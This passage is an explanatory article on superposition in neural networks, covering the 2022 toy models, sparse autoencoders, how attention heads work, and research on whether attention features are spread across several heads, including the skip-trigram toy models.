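# Superposition in attention heads and across layers

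## Superposition in neurons, and how an attention head works

In a neural network, superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, or a piece of computation, that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in an image or a word that refers to a particular famous person. Researchers usually take each feature to be a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the outputs of a layer's units. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, so whenever one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too. This is called interference.

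The idea of superposition comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs. Single neurons are the obvious place to start, and in some image classifiers many neurons respond to one recognisable thing. In language models, however, most neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which the field calls polysemanticity. Superposition is one possible explanation, since a network that represents more features than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A network could represent exactly as many features as it has neurons, along directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, and every neuron would then respond to several features.

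Researchers developed the theory of superposition on small models of neurons. Today's language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) and spread their computation over dozens of layers. Since 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to extend the theory to heads and to features that several layers compute together. Understanding this work requires some knowledge of the neuron theory and of how a head works.

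### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen themselves. An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network squeezes x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

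h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, b is a list of constants (the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance I_i:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The n-by-n Gram matrix WᵀW describes all the geometry of the feature vectors. Its entry in row j and column i is the dot product W_j · W_i, which is how much of feature i's activation appears in the readout of feature j. A diagonal entry near 1 means the network represents that feature, and a diagonal entry near 0 means it does not. The off-diagonal entries give the interference between every pair of different features.

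Take away the ReLU and superposition disappears. The loss of the linear network behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where the first sum shrinks as the network represents more features and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network the second sum always eats up the gain from an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

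To see what the ReLU changes, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features active at once:

L = (1−S)ⁿ L_n + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + Sⁿ L_0

When S is close to 1, the last two terms dominate. L_0 only penalises positive biases. L_1 covers inputs with a single active feature, and if that feature i has strength 1, its interference term is Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)². A negative dot product adds nothing to this sum, because the ReLU cuts the result to zero. A small positive one also adds nothing if a negative bias pushes the result below zero. Overlap therefore increases the loss mainly when several features are active together, which is rare in sparse data.

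The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Setting W = [1, −1] places the features in opposite directions, called an antipodal arrangement, and the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. The network rebuilds a feature exactly when it is the only one active, but the two partly cancel when both are active. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and give both features importance 1. With no bias, the antipodal arrangement has an expected error of p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always guessing the average for the second gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.003 for the antipodal arrangement and 0.031 for the alternative. The antipodal arrangement has the lower error when p is below 4/7. The trained networks also switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, overlapping it with another and giving it its own dimension,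 which Elhage and colleagues describe as a phase change.

### Five features in two dimensions

Later work on attention borrows an example in which a network has two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance. On dense data, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs and left out the least important. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

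The Gram matrix of five unit vectors arranged in a regular pentagon follows from the angles between them. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring vectors are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81.

| Readout of | 1 active | 2 active | 3 active | 4 active | 5 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
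| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The readouts are then the first column. The ReLU removes the two negative entries, but the two neighbours still have false readouts of 0.31. A slight negative bias reduces these. It also lowers the readout for feature 1, which the trained networks offset by making all the vectors slightly longer.

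When features 1 and 3 are active together, adding their columns gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. Before any bias is applied, the output for the absent feature is about three times the output for either active one. This makes the pentagon a bad code for dense data. Two or more features coincide in 81% of inputs if each is active half the time, but in only 8% if each is active a tenth of the time.

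Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets, as D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/2, and a feature at a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In larger networks with equally important features, the scores clustered at such fractions, each corresponding to a particular polygon or solid. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model, and Anthropic researchers later found in experiments that it depends on how many features share the available dimensions and on how long the model is trained.

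The theory has held up better on how many features fit. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, requires on the order of k log(n/k) measurements to recover a list of n numbers, k of them nonzero. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found nearly the same rule in trained toy models with up to 10,000 features. Let E be the average number of features active at once and m the network's width. When m is below a critical value of order E log(n/E), the network represents only some features and gives the others vectors of near-zero length, even when all the features are statistically identical. Above that value, every feature gets a vector, and the error falls roughly as 1/m. Superposition occurs in both regimes, since the network represents more features than it has dimensions in each.

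### From storage to neurons

Elhage and colleagues reserve the word neuron for axes that the architecture singles out, usually by applying a function such as ReLU to each of them separately. They call a basis made of such axes a privileged basis. The hidden numbers in this model are not neurons in this sense. Rotating all the columns of W together would not change the network's behavior, so no axis of the hidden space has a particular meaning.

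"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a second network, with a ReLU on its hidden layer, trained to compute the absolute value of each input. The straightforward method takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and only 40 neurons, the network dedicated each neuron to a single feature when the data was dense. As features became rarer, more neurons responded to several features, and when each feature was active once in a thousand inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. A network can thus compute with overlapping features as well as store them. This result is more relevant to attention heads than the pentagon arrangement of five stored features, because attention heads perform computation.

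The evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect in 2022. The toy model predicts a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons within one layer, with more polysemantic ones where features are rarer. People had already seen both patterns in real networks, but these observations were only consistent with superposition and didn't establish it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, still described the team's own tests on real models as inconclusive.

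### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody has a list of the features. If the hypothesis is right, though, it should be possible to recover one, by looking for a large dictionary of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector a and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

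The list f has many more entries than a, and each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction. The shape is the toy model turned inside out: the toy model goes from many features to few dimensions and back, while the autoencoder goes from few dimensions to many features and back. Its standard loss is

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most entries of f to zero. The columns of W_dec need a limit on their length, because otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty by shrinking f and stretching the columns, without making f any sparser.

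Two scores describe the result: L0 and reconstruction error. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in f per token, the unit of text a model reads (a word or part of one). A lower L0 means f is sparser. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between a and â, which researchers often express as a share of the variance of the activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes â a less accurate copy of a, so the error means little without the corresponding L0.

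Good scores do not prove that the directions are the ones the network uses. One difficulty is that the researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a feature for scientists in a small dictionary splits in a larger one into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and neither version is obviously the right one. Anthropic tried choosing the size that gives the shortest total description of the dictionary and activations, which recovered the true number of features on synthetic data. In the same notes, Anthropic raises the concern that a sparse dictionary may be only a convenient way to view real activations, revealing some features and hiding others.

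### Inside an attention layer

The standard vocabulary for attention comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back to it. A transformer has two kinds of layers. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and process each position separately, so only attention layers move information between positions.

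An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. The 2021 paper remarked that the layers must somehow be communicating in superposition.

Let X be the matrix with one row per token and d_model columns, holding the residual stream at some layer. The attention layer adds to it

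Σ_h A_h X W_OV,h

where h runs over the heads and

A_h = softmax(X W_QK,h Xᵀ)

(The 2021 paper writes tokens as columns, so its products run in the opposite order.) The computation goes in steps:

1. The product x_i W_QK,h x_jᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions i and j. It is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two tokens separately. Positions later than i get no score, since a language model may not look ahead.
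2. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so that each row of A_h is positive and sums to one. Entry (i, j) is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. Researchers call A_h the attention pattern.
3. Multiplying A_h by X mixes the rows of X in those shares.
4. Multiplying by W_OV,h turns the mixture into what the head writes at position i.

Textbooks join the results of all heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large matrix. This is algebraically the same as summing the heads' separate outputs, but the sum makes it clearer that heads within a layer run independently and that their outputs are added together.

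An attention head's behaviour depends on two matrices. W_QK determines where the head attends and is part of the QK circuit, named after the query and key vectors. W_OV determines what the head copies from the attended token and what effect the copy has, and is part of the OV circuit, named after output and value. In a one-layer model without MLPs, all the nonlinearity is in the choice of where to attend, so fixing the attention patterns at their recorded values makes the output a linear function of the input tokens.

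Both matrices are d_model by d_model, but each is the product of two thin matrices, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_V W_O, with an inner dimension called d_head, so their rank is at most d_head. The models in the 2021 paper typically had 12 heads with d_head = 64, so d_model was 768. Such a head compares tokens along at most 64 dimensions and carries at most 64 dimensions of information from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues noted that a second head sometimes has the same attention pattern, which lets the two heads together move more dimensions of information. They also noted that many tasks, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense, need far fewer than 64 dimensions, but an ordinary head uses a single attention pattern for everything it moves.

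### Skip-trigrams

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, multiplying out a head's QK and OV circuits gives two tables over pairs of vocabulary tokens. The QK table contains the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV table contains how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

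Together, the tables give rules of the form "[A] earlier, [B] now, so [C] next", which Elhage and colleagues named skip-trigrams. Most of those they found were a kind of copying. Suppose "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but is split into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. A head can then attend from "R" back to the full name and predict "alph". Other skip-trigrams contain bits of knowledge. For example, "Israel" earlier and "K" now make "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", more likely.

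A single head cannot hold an arbitrary set of these rules. It represents a function of three tokens as a product of two functions of two tokens, f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier token, b the present one and c the next. For example, to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". But the OV circuit acts only on "keep", whichever token attends to it, so it has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both cases. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Errors like these were common in the trained models. Anthropic based the first claim that heads can be in superposition on conflicts of this sort.

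In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. In the two-layer models, a first-layer head copied information about each token to the next position. A second-layer head, which Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, used that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

The 2022 toy model leaves out much of this. It has one layer of neurons and a list of features chosen by the experimenters, and it moves no information between tokens. Its central argument, that negative overlap causes no error, depends on a ReLU after the readout, whereas a head's output enters the residual stream without one. It is also unclear whether the scarce resource would be the heads in a layer or the 64 dimensions inside each head. Knowing the features does not help much either. *When Is an Attention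 Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, each in its own orthogonal part of the residual stream. The heads still did not have to specialize by factor, because the task constrains only the sum of their outputs.

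## What it would mean for attention heads to be in superposition

Training constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so several heads can jointly perform one piece of computation. An attention feature is a single interpretable operation that moves information between tokens. For example, when "Harry" appears a second time in a text, a model may attend to the "Potter" that followed the first "Harry" and predict "Potter" again. Anthropic's researchers usually write "attentional feature". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "attention unit" instead, to avoid confusion with features that are directions in activation space.

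Attention head superposition is the hypothesis that a layer implements more attention features than it has heads, with each feature spread over several heads. Suppose a layer has H heads and K attention features. Feature k has its own attention pattern B_k and its own linear map U_k, which turns the attended token into what the feature writes. According to the hypothesis, the heads approximate the sum of the features:

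Σ_h A_h X W_OV,h ≈ Σ_k B_k X U_k, with K > H

The features have to be sparse, so most rows of each B_k are zero. A real head cannot have a row of zeros, because the attention weights in each row sum to one. But when there is no relevant token to attend to, it can put nearly all of its attention on the first token, a common behaviour called an attention sink.

If attention heads are in superposition, He et al. predict that one attention feature should draw on several heads and that one head should take part in several attention features. Both predictions can also hold in a layer without superposition. For example, suppose a layer has two heads and two features, P and Q. The first head has the output map U_Q and the second has U_P − U_Q. When P applies, both heads attend to the relevant token and their outputs add up to U_P. When Q applies, only the first head attends and the output is U_Q.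 Feature P therefore draws on two heads, and the first head takes part in two features, even though there are no more features than heads. The output is exact as long as P and Q do not apply at the same position.

If the two jobs do apply at the same position and require attention to different tokens, the first head has to divide its attention between those tokens, and both outputs get worse. Heads can therefore interfere with each other's jobs even when a layer has few features, because attention shares must sum to one, a constraint that neurons don't have.

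### Superposition and polysemanticity

Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, complains that researchers and grantmakers often treat "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms. They differ in whether some rotation of the activations could give every feature its own axis. In superposition no rotation can, because there are more features than dimensions. If there are fewer features than dimensions, such a rotation may exist, even if the individual neurons look confusing.

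Chan lists several ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. Training may settle on a solution that mixes unrelated features even though there are enough neurons for all of them. A neuron may respond to two features because they tend to occur together. Some computations also require mixing. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a neuron that works on x + y then appears to respond to two unrelated inputs. A network might also use features that are not directions, or memorise its data in something like a lookup table with no meaningful features. Chan had no example from a real model, and expected superposition to explain a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

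Chan extends most of this to attention heads in a footnote. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an interactive tool that Anthropic built for inspecting heads, also describes a simpler way for one head to do unrelated jobs. A head's output can vary along up to d_head dimensions, so the head can write the results of these jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart by reading that head alone. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues call this superposition by definition, but it isn't by Chan's definition, because two polysemantic neurons can represent two features exactly, along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The argument about heads holds under either definition.

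Some writers use "superposition" more loosely. Derek Larson's *Expanding the Scope of Superposition* (2023) introduces it as a neuron firing for multiple, disparate signals, and notes that research had so far focused on one type. Under that definition alone, every head with two functions would be in superposition, and the hypothesis would be very easy to confirm.

It is more useful to distinguish three situations. One head can perform several tasks. Several heads can share one task, because it is too big for one head or because their errors partly cancel. A layer can also have more sparse tasks than it has room for, and only this third situation is superposition in the sense used in the theory of neurons.

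### How much room a layer has

For neurons, room means the number of dimensions. An attention layer has at least three limits.

The number of heads limits how many different things a layer can do with the same attended token. When position i attends to token j, the layer writes

Σ_h A_h(i, j) x_j W_OV,h

For a fixed x_j, this is a weighted sum of H fixed vectors, one per head, with weights between 0 and 1. If the same token has to produce independent outputs in more than H contexts, the heads cannot provide all of them exactly. For example, "keep" should lead to "mind" after "in" and to "bay" after "at". This case most closely matches the 2022 toy model, with K features represented in only H dimensions, except that attention weights can't be negative.

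This limit matters less when the jobs attend to different kinds of tokens, because d_head then determines how many of them fit into one head. A head with 64 dimensions could do three unrelated jobs of 20 dimensions each without overlap, so twelve such heads could hold 36 attention features. K would then be greater than H without any superposition, so having more features than heads is not enough to show superposition. The number of features that fit without overlap also depends on what counts as one feature. If every single direction that a head can read and write were a feature, the same twelve heads could hold 768 of them.

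A head might also move more than 64 sparse features through its 64 dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which would be ordinary superposition within a single head. Chan allows for superposition both across heads and within one. Conversely, a task that moves 100 dimensions of information needs two heads with the same attention pattern, even if the rest of the layer is unused.

The rank of W_QK limits how precisely a head can select which tokens to attend to. To find earlier copies of the current token, the head has to represent a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 64 dimensions, so the vectors of different tokens overlap and some false matches get high scores. Two heads cannot combine their ranks to make one more precise comparison, because each applies the softmax to its own scores. But if both attend to the right token and their false matches fall on different tokens, the sum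 of their outputs favours the right one.

Nobody knows how many of these matching dimensions a typical attention feature needs. He et al. trained a substitute for attention layers and found that it performed worse with fewer of these dimensions, especially below the original number, which suggests that choosing where to attend takes more than one dimension. Luger et al. think most attention features may fit into two to six dimensions, but some may need nearly all of d_head.

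An attention feature can also spread over heads without reaching any of these limits. Two of twelve heads could have the same attention pattern and each write half of the output. Their sum would be exactly what one head would write alone, so the training loss would be the same for both arrangements.

### Heads with several jobs

One head in a small four-layer transformer without MLPs has at least three jobs on web text and code. In some places it attends to the last few tokens, and in others it acts as an induction head. At the start of an indented line of code, it often attends to an earlier line with a deeper indentation. The model's predictions depend on all three jobs. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text, at the position where the job matters, cut the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25% on induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts, and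 from 100% to 80% on prompts where the head attends to the last few tokens. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, but it doesn't show that other heads share the jobs or that the layer lacked the capacity to keep them separate.

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", are a similar case. He and colleagues cite findings that the same heads also complete acronyms, copy tokens and help with greater-than comparisons. The number of jobs depends on how one counts, since days and numbers could be separate jobs or a single job of naming the next item in a sequence. Luger and colleagues lean towards one job here, and warn that methods which allow each feature only one output direction split succession into many pieces. If features are counted finely enough, almost any head would have dozens, though its 64 dimensions might have room for them all.

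He and colleagues also point to heads that researchers cannot interpret. They cite a survey of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, as having failed to interpret more than 90% of its heads, but the survey classed at least 90% of the heads as having several unrelated roles and about 9% as plausibly having just one. Finding that a head has several roles is different from finding no recognisable role, and neither shows that a layer has too few heads to give each role its own. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that the true features and computations of a language model are unknown, which makes it hard to tell a head with several jobs from one that does part of a larger job.

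### Three tasks in two heads

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked for attention head superposition in factual recall, where a model completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Factual recall was a sensible place to look because the model's representation of a famous subject contains many facts, completing the prompt requires one of them, and a model can probably recall more kinds of facts than it has heads.

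They describe a hypothetical case in which two heads, X and Y, serve three tasks, A, B and C. When X attends, it adds 1 to the answer for A and 2 to the answer for B, and subtracts 2 from the answer for C. When Y attends, it adds 1 for A, subtracts 2 for B and adds 2 for C.

| Task | Heads that attend | Answer for A | Answer for B | Answer for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
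| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| B and C together | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the right answer has the highest value, so two heads are enough for three tasks. The fourth row follows from the same numbers, though it is not part of their example. If B and C apply together, both heads attend, the answers for B and C cancel, and the model gives the answer for A even though A does not apply, so the scheme works only if B and C rarely apply together.

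This is superposition in the same sense as in neurons. The two heads' outputs span only two dimensions, the answer for A and the difference between the answers for B and C. B and C therefore form an antipodal pair, like the two features that share one dimension in the 2022 toy model. The second and third rows have an unwanted 1 for A because attention cannot be negative. Subtracting Y from X would remove it, but a head can only add its output.

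The scheme requires heads to pick out different facts depending on the question. It does not describe the heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, because too little of the model's recall worked that way. Some heads extracted the same facts about a subject regardless of the question, so "basketball" became more likely even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads responded to the question and made many possible answers more likely, such as the names of countries in general. The right answer became the most likely because both kinds of head contributed to it.

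They call this constructive interference, but it is not interference in the sense of the neuron theory. They compare it to a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6. Each part has a clear job that can be understood separately, and the jobs don't have to share space.

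Chughtai and colleagues found polysemantic heads. One head most strongly promoted words about drinks, wrestling, guns and the stock market. Another helped answer questions about both sports and countries, though it may have had only one function. Most of the words it promoted were about places and positions, and the name of a sport can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". Chughtai and colleagues also ask why models often have several induction heads, and whether heads that copy names and heads that suppress them could form a single unit. Such groups are consistent with superposition, but equally consistent with several heads sharing a job to improve accuracy.

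### Heads that make sense on their own

If attention features were generally spread thinly across heads, it would be surprising to find single heads with clear functions. Luger and colleagues examined four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and found several clear functions. Four heads are too few to show what share of heads are like this, especially since the researchers chose one of them because its functions separated so cleanly.

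One of the four is an induction head that works on rhymes. At the end of a line of verse, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. The researchers split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. The main pair was a feature for a vowel sound at the end of the current line and a feature for a line break after the same sound. The head then copies the token it attends to, like any other induction head.

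Another head, in an early layer, has three jobs. Earlier work described it as measuring the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". Luger and colleagues projected the head's query, key and output vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most, and the jobs formed separate clusters for each type of vector. They were surprised to find that, among years, the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They leave open whether superposition is involved. A first step would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original's output.

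A third head looked polysemantic at first but may have a single function. Earlier work had found that it picks out the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it attends more broadly to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The features that mark such content in a quiz and in a dialogue are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Counting the features the head responds to would suggest that it has many functions. The researchers' best guess is that it has one, though they checked only a handful of examples.

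The fourth head is hard to interpret for a reason unrelated to superposition. When a sentence lists five cities as belonging to one country and one of them is in a different country, the head attends more from the country to that city than to any of the others in 98% of cases. On ordinary text, its attention often seemed random. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A head can therefore look uninterpretable to people who see only the words, because its attention depends on information that earlier layers have added. This weakens the case for treating uninterpretable heads as evidence of superposition.

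The two research groups also disagree about what would settle the matter. He and colleagues report that about a quarter of the attention units their method learned draw on several heads. In one of their examples, two heads contribute almost equally to a unit that predicts "you" by induction, and each is itself an induction head. Luger and colleagues, writing a year later, suspect that some attention features do spread over several heads but say that there is no confirmed example in a real language model. They exclude groups of heads that each make sense alone, even if the group does something complex. They would accept a behaviour that is hard to make out in any single head but clear when several are examined together. They would also like to see a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Without such a case, they write,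 it isn't clear that the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads.

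## The skip-trigram toy models and their simpler solutions

In May 2023, Anthropic built the first toy model of attention head superposition by training small one-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The researchers expected heads to do more general things too, but thought skip-trigrams were enough to demonstrate superposition.

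The skip-trigram rules in the toy models begin with the same token. For example, if [0] appeared earlier, [0]…[1]→[4] means that [4] follows [1], and [0]…[2]→[5] means that [5] follows [2]. Anthropic called such rules OV-incoherent because the right output depends on the token a head attends from, but the head's OV circuit acts only on the token it attends to. The phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are OV-incoherent too.

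The argument for superposition ran as follows:

1. To implement [0]…[1]→[4], a head attends from [1] back to [0] and raises the logit of [4].
2. A head that attends to [0] from both [1] and [2] writes the same output both times, so it cannot raise [4] in one case and [5] in the other.
3. If there are more such rules than heads, there is no way to give each rule its own head.
4. In the trained models with more rules than heads, each rule drew on at least two heads.

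Anthropic concluded that the rules were in superposition across heads, much as features can be in superposition across neurons. The researchers diagrammed where each head attended and which logits it changed. The diagrams were simple for a few rules but soon became too complex to read, although the researchers saw hints of regular geometry in them. Anthropic also warned that studying one head in isolation can be misleading.

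A head does write the same output whenever it gives all its attention to [0], but it was wrong to assume that the completion must come from [0].

### Two heads are enough

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can fit a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss. The researchers had not understood the algorithm in the May models, so they studied a simpler model with two heads. Its algorithm works like this:

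- Head 0 always attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit of the token that would complete the rule. From [1] it predicts [4], and from [2] it predicts [5], whether or not [0] has appeared.
- Head 1 attends to [0] if [0] is present, and then writes nothing. If [0] is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of Head 0's output.

Suppose Head 0 adds 10 to the logit of its prediction and there are 12 possible tokens.

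| Context | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0] present | [1] | +10 for [4] | 0 | +10 for [4] |
| [0] present | [2] | +10 for [5] | 0 | +10 for [5] |
| [0] absent | [1] | +10 for [4] | −10 for [4] | 0 |
| [0] absent | [2] | +10 for [5] | −10 for [5] | 0 |

When [0] is present, the correct token gets a probability of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 11), or about 99.95%. Otherwise, all logits are equal and each of the 12 tokens gets a probability of 1/12. Head 1 only needs to rank attention scores, such as 20 for [0], 10 for any copy of the current token and 0 for everything else. Earlier copies of the current token don't cause errors, because attending to them produces the same output as attending to the current token itself.

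The rule [0]…[3]→[6] can be added without another head, by adding one entry to Head 0's OV table and the opposite entry to Head 1's. The head dimension, d_head, limits the number of rules because each completion needs its own direction for the logits to be exact. With 64 dimensions per head, roughly 64 completions fit before their directions have to overlap.

The number of different outputs a layer can produce from one attended token is still limited. This algorithm avoids that limit because the current token supplies the completion and [0] only determines whether Head 1 cancels it. If the embeddings were also trained, a single head might be enough, because the direct path from the current token to the prediction could replace Head 0.

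The same approach works for the "keep" phrases. One head can attend from "in" to itself and predict "mind", and from "at" to itself and predict "bay", while another cancels both predictions unless "keep" appeared earlier. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes errors such as "keep … in bay" to using a single head to capture the whole phrase, and proposes a new form of attention that scores three tokens jointly, but two ordinary heads are enough for these two phrases alone.

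Anthropic added that the heads in models trained on this task divide the skip-trigrams between them, rather than separating cleanly into a predicting head and a cancelling head. For example, Head 0 could predict and Head 1 cancel for some rules, with the roles swapped for the others. Every rule would then use both heads, and each head would take part in every rule. The superposition hypothesis predicts both patterns, but here they would appear without any shortage of heads.

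The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. They had not shown that the May models contained no superposition, since they had worked out the algorithm of only one two-head model. But having more rules than heads no longer implied that the heads were overloaded. Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* described a different toy model, with five attention features to fit into two heads.

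Like the skip-trigram models, one toy model with only 50 neurons did better than a simple count seemed to allow. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, and its loss was lower than it could have reached by computing just 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs, which in effect added an unintended mixing matrix to the training targets. The advantage grew with the size of that matrix and vanished without it.

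### When pairs of heads run short

Pairs of heads with opposite signs also appear in models trained on other tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies attention models that have to infer linear relationships from examples in their input. With enough heads, a model learns a separate pair for each task, one positive and one negative, so two tasks take four heads.

In the trained three-head model, Head 1 was negative, Head 2 was positive, and Head 3 was negative for one task and positive for the other. The study calls this superposition. In one respect the term fits better here than in the skip-trigram example, because the model shares a head only for lack of a fourth and only approximates what four heads would do. The arrangement still differs from superposition in the neuron theory because it doesn't depend on the two tasks being rare. In the neuron theory, sharing does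 little harm because features are rarely active together.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) raises the possibility of superposition in heads that copy tokens by skip-trigram. Its preliminary evidence comes from heads whose average attention is imperfect. To test whether the imperfection serves a purpose, the researchers removed all the other heads, sharpened the remaining head's attention and checked whether it performed better or worse. This test can help show whether a head's attention pattern makes sense only alongside those of other heads. However, the July algorithm shows that heads can depend on one another in this way without being in superposition.

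### Two heads with opposite preferences

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, tried to find a better example. In their task the current token is always the same, so a head never has to produce different outputs for different current tokens. The task is difficult because the right output depends on the combination of two earlier tokens.

The inputs are sequences of the numbers 0 to 11. In a signal sequence, the last token is 0 and exactly two of the earlier tokens are between 1 and 4, possibly the same number twice. There are ten such pairs, ignoring order, and each has its own arbitrarily chosen completion. For example, 1 and 4 lead to 3, and two 3s lead to 7. The other sequences are noise, with the context and the completion drawn at random from 5 to 11.

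Greenspan and Wynroe trained a one-layer model with two heads and a d_head of 5 that solved the task perfectly. Each head gave nearly all its attention to one signal token, chosen by a fixed order of priority. In their main example, Head 0 attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 used the reverse order, so when the two signal tokens differed, each head attended to a different one.

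The order of preference also carries information. If Head 0 attends to 3, there can be no 2 in the context, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. The head can therefore leave out the completion for the pair 2 and 3. The table shows an idealised version of what each head does, with "34" meaning the completion of the pair 3 and 4.

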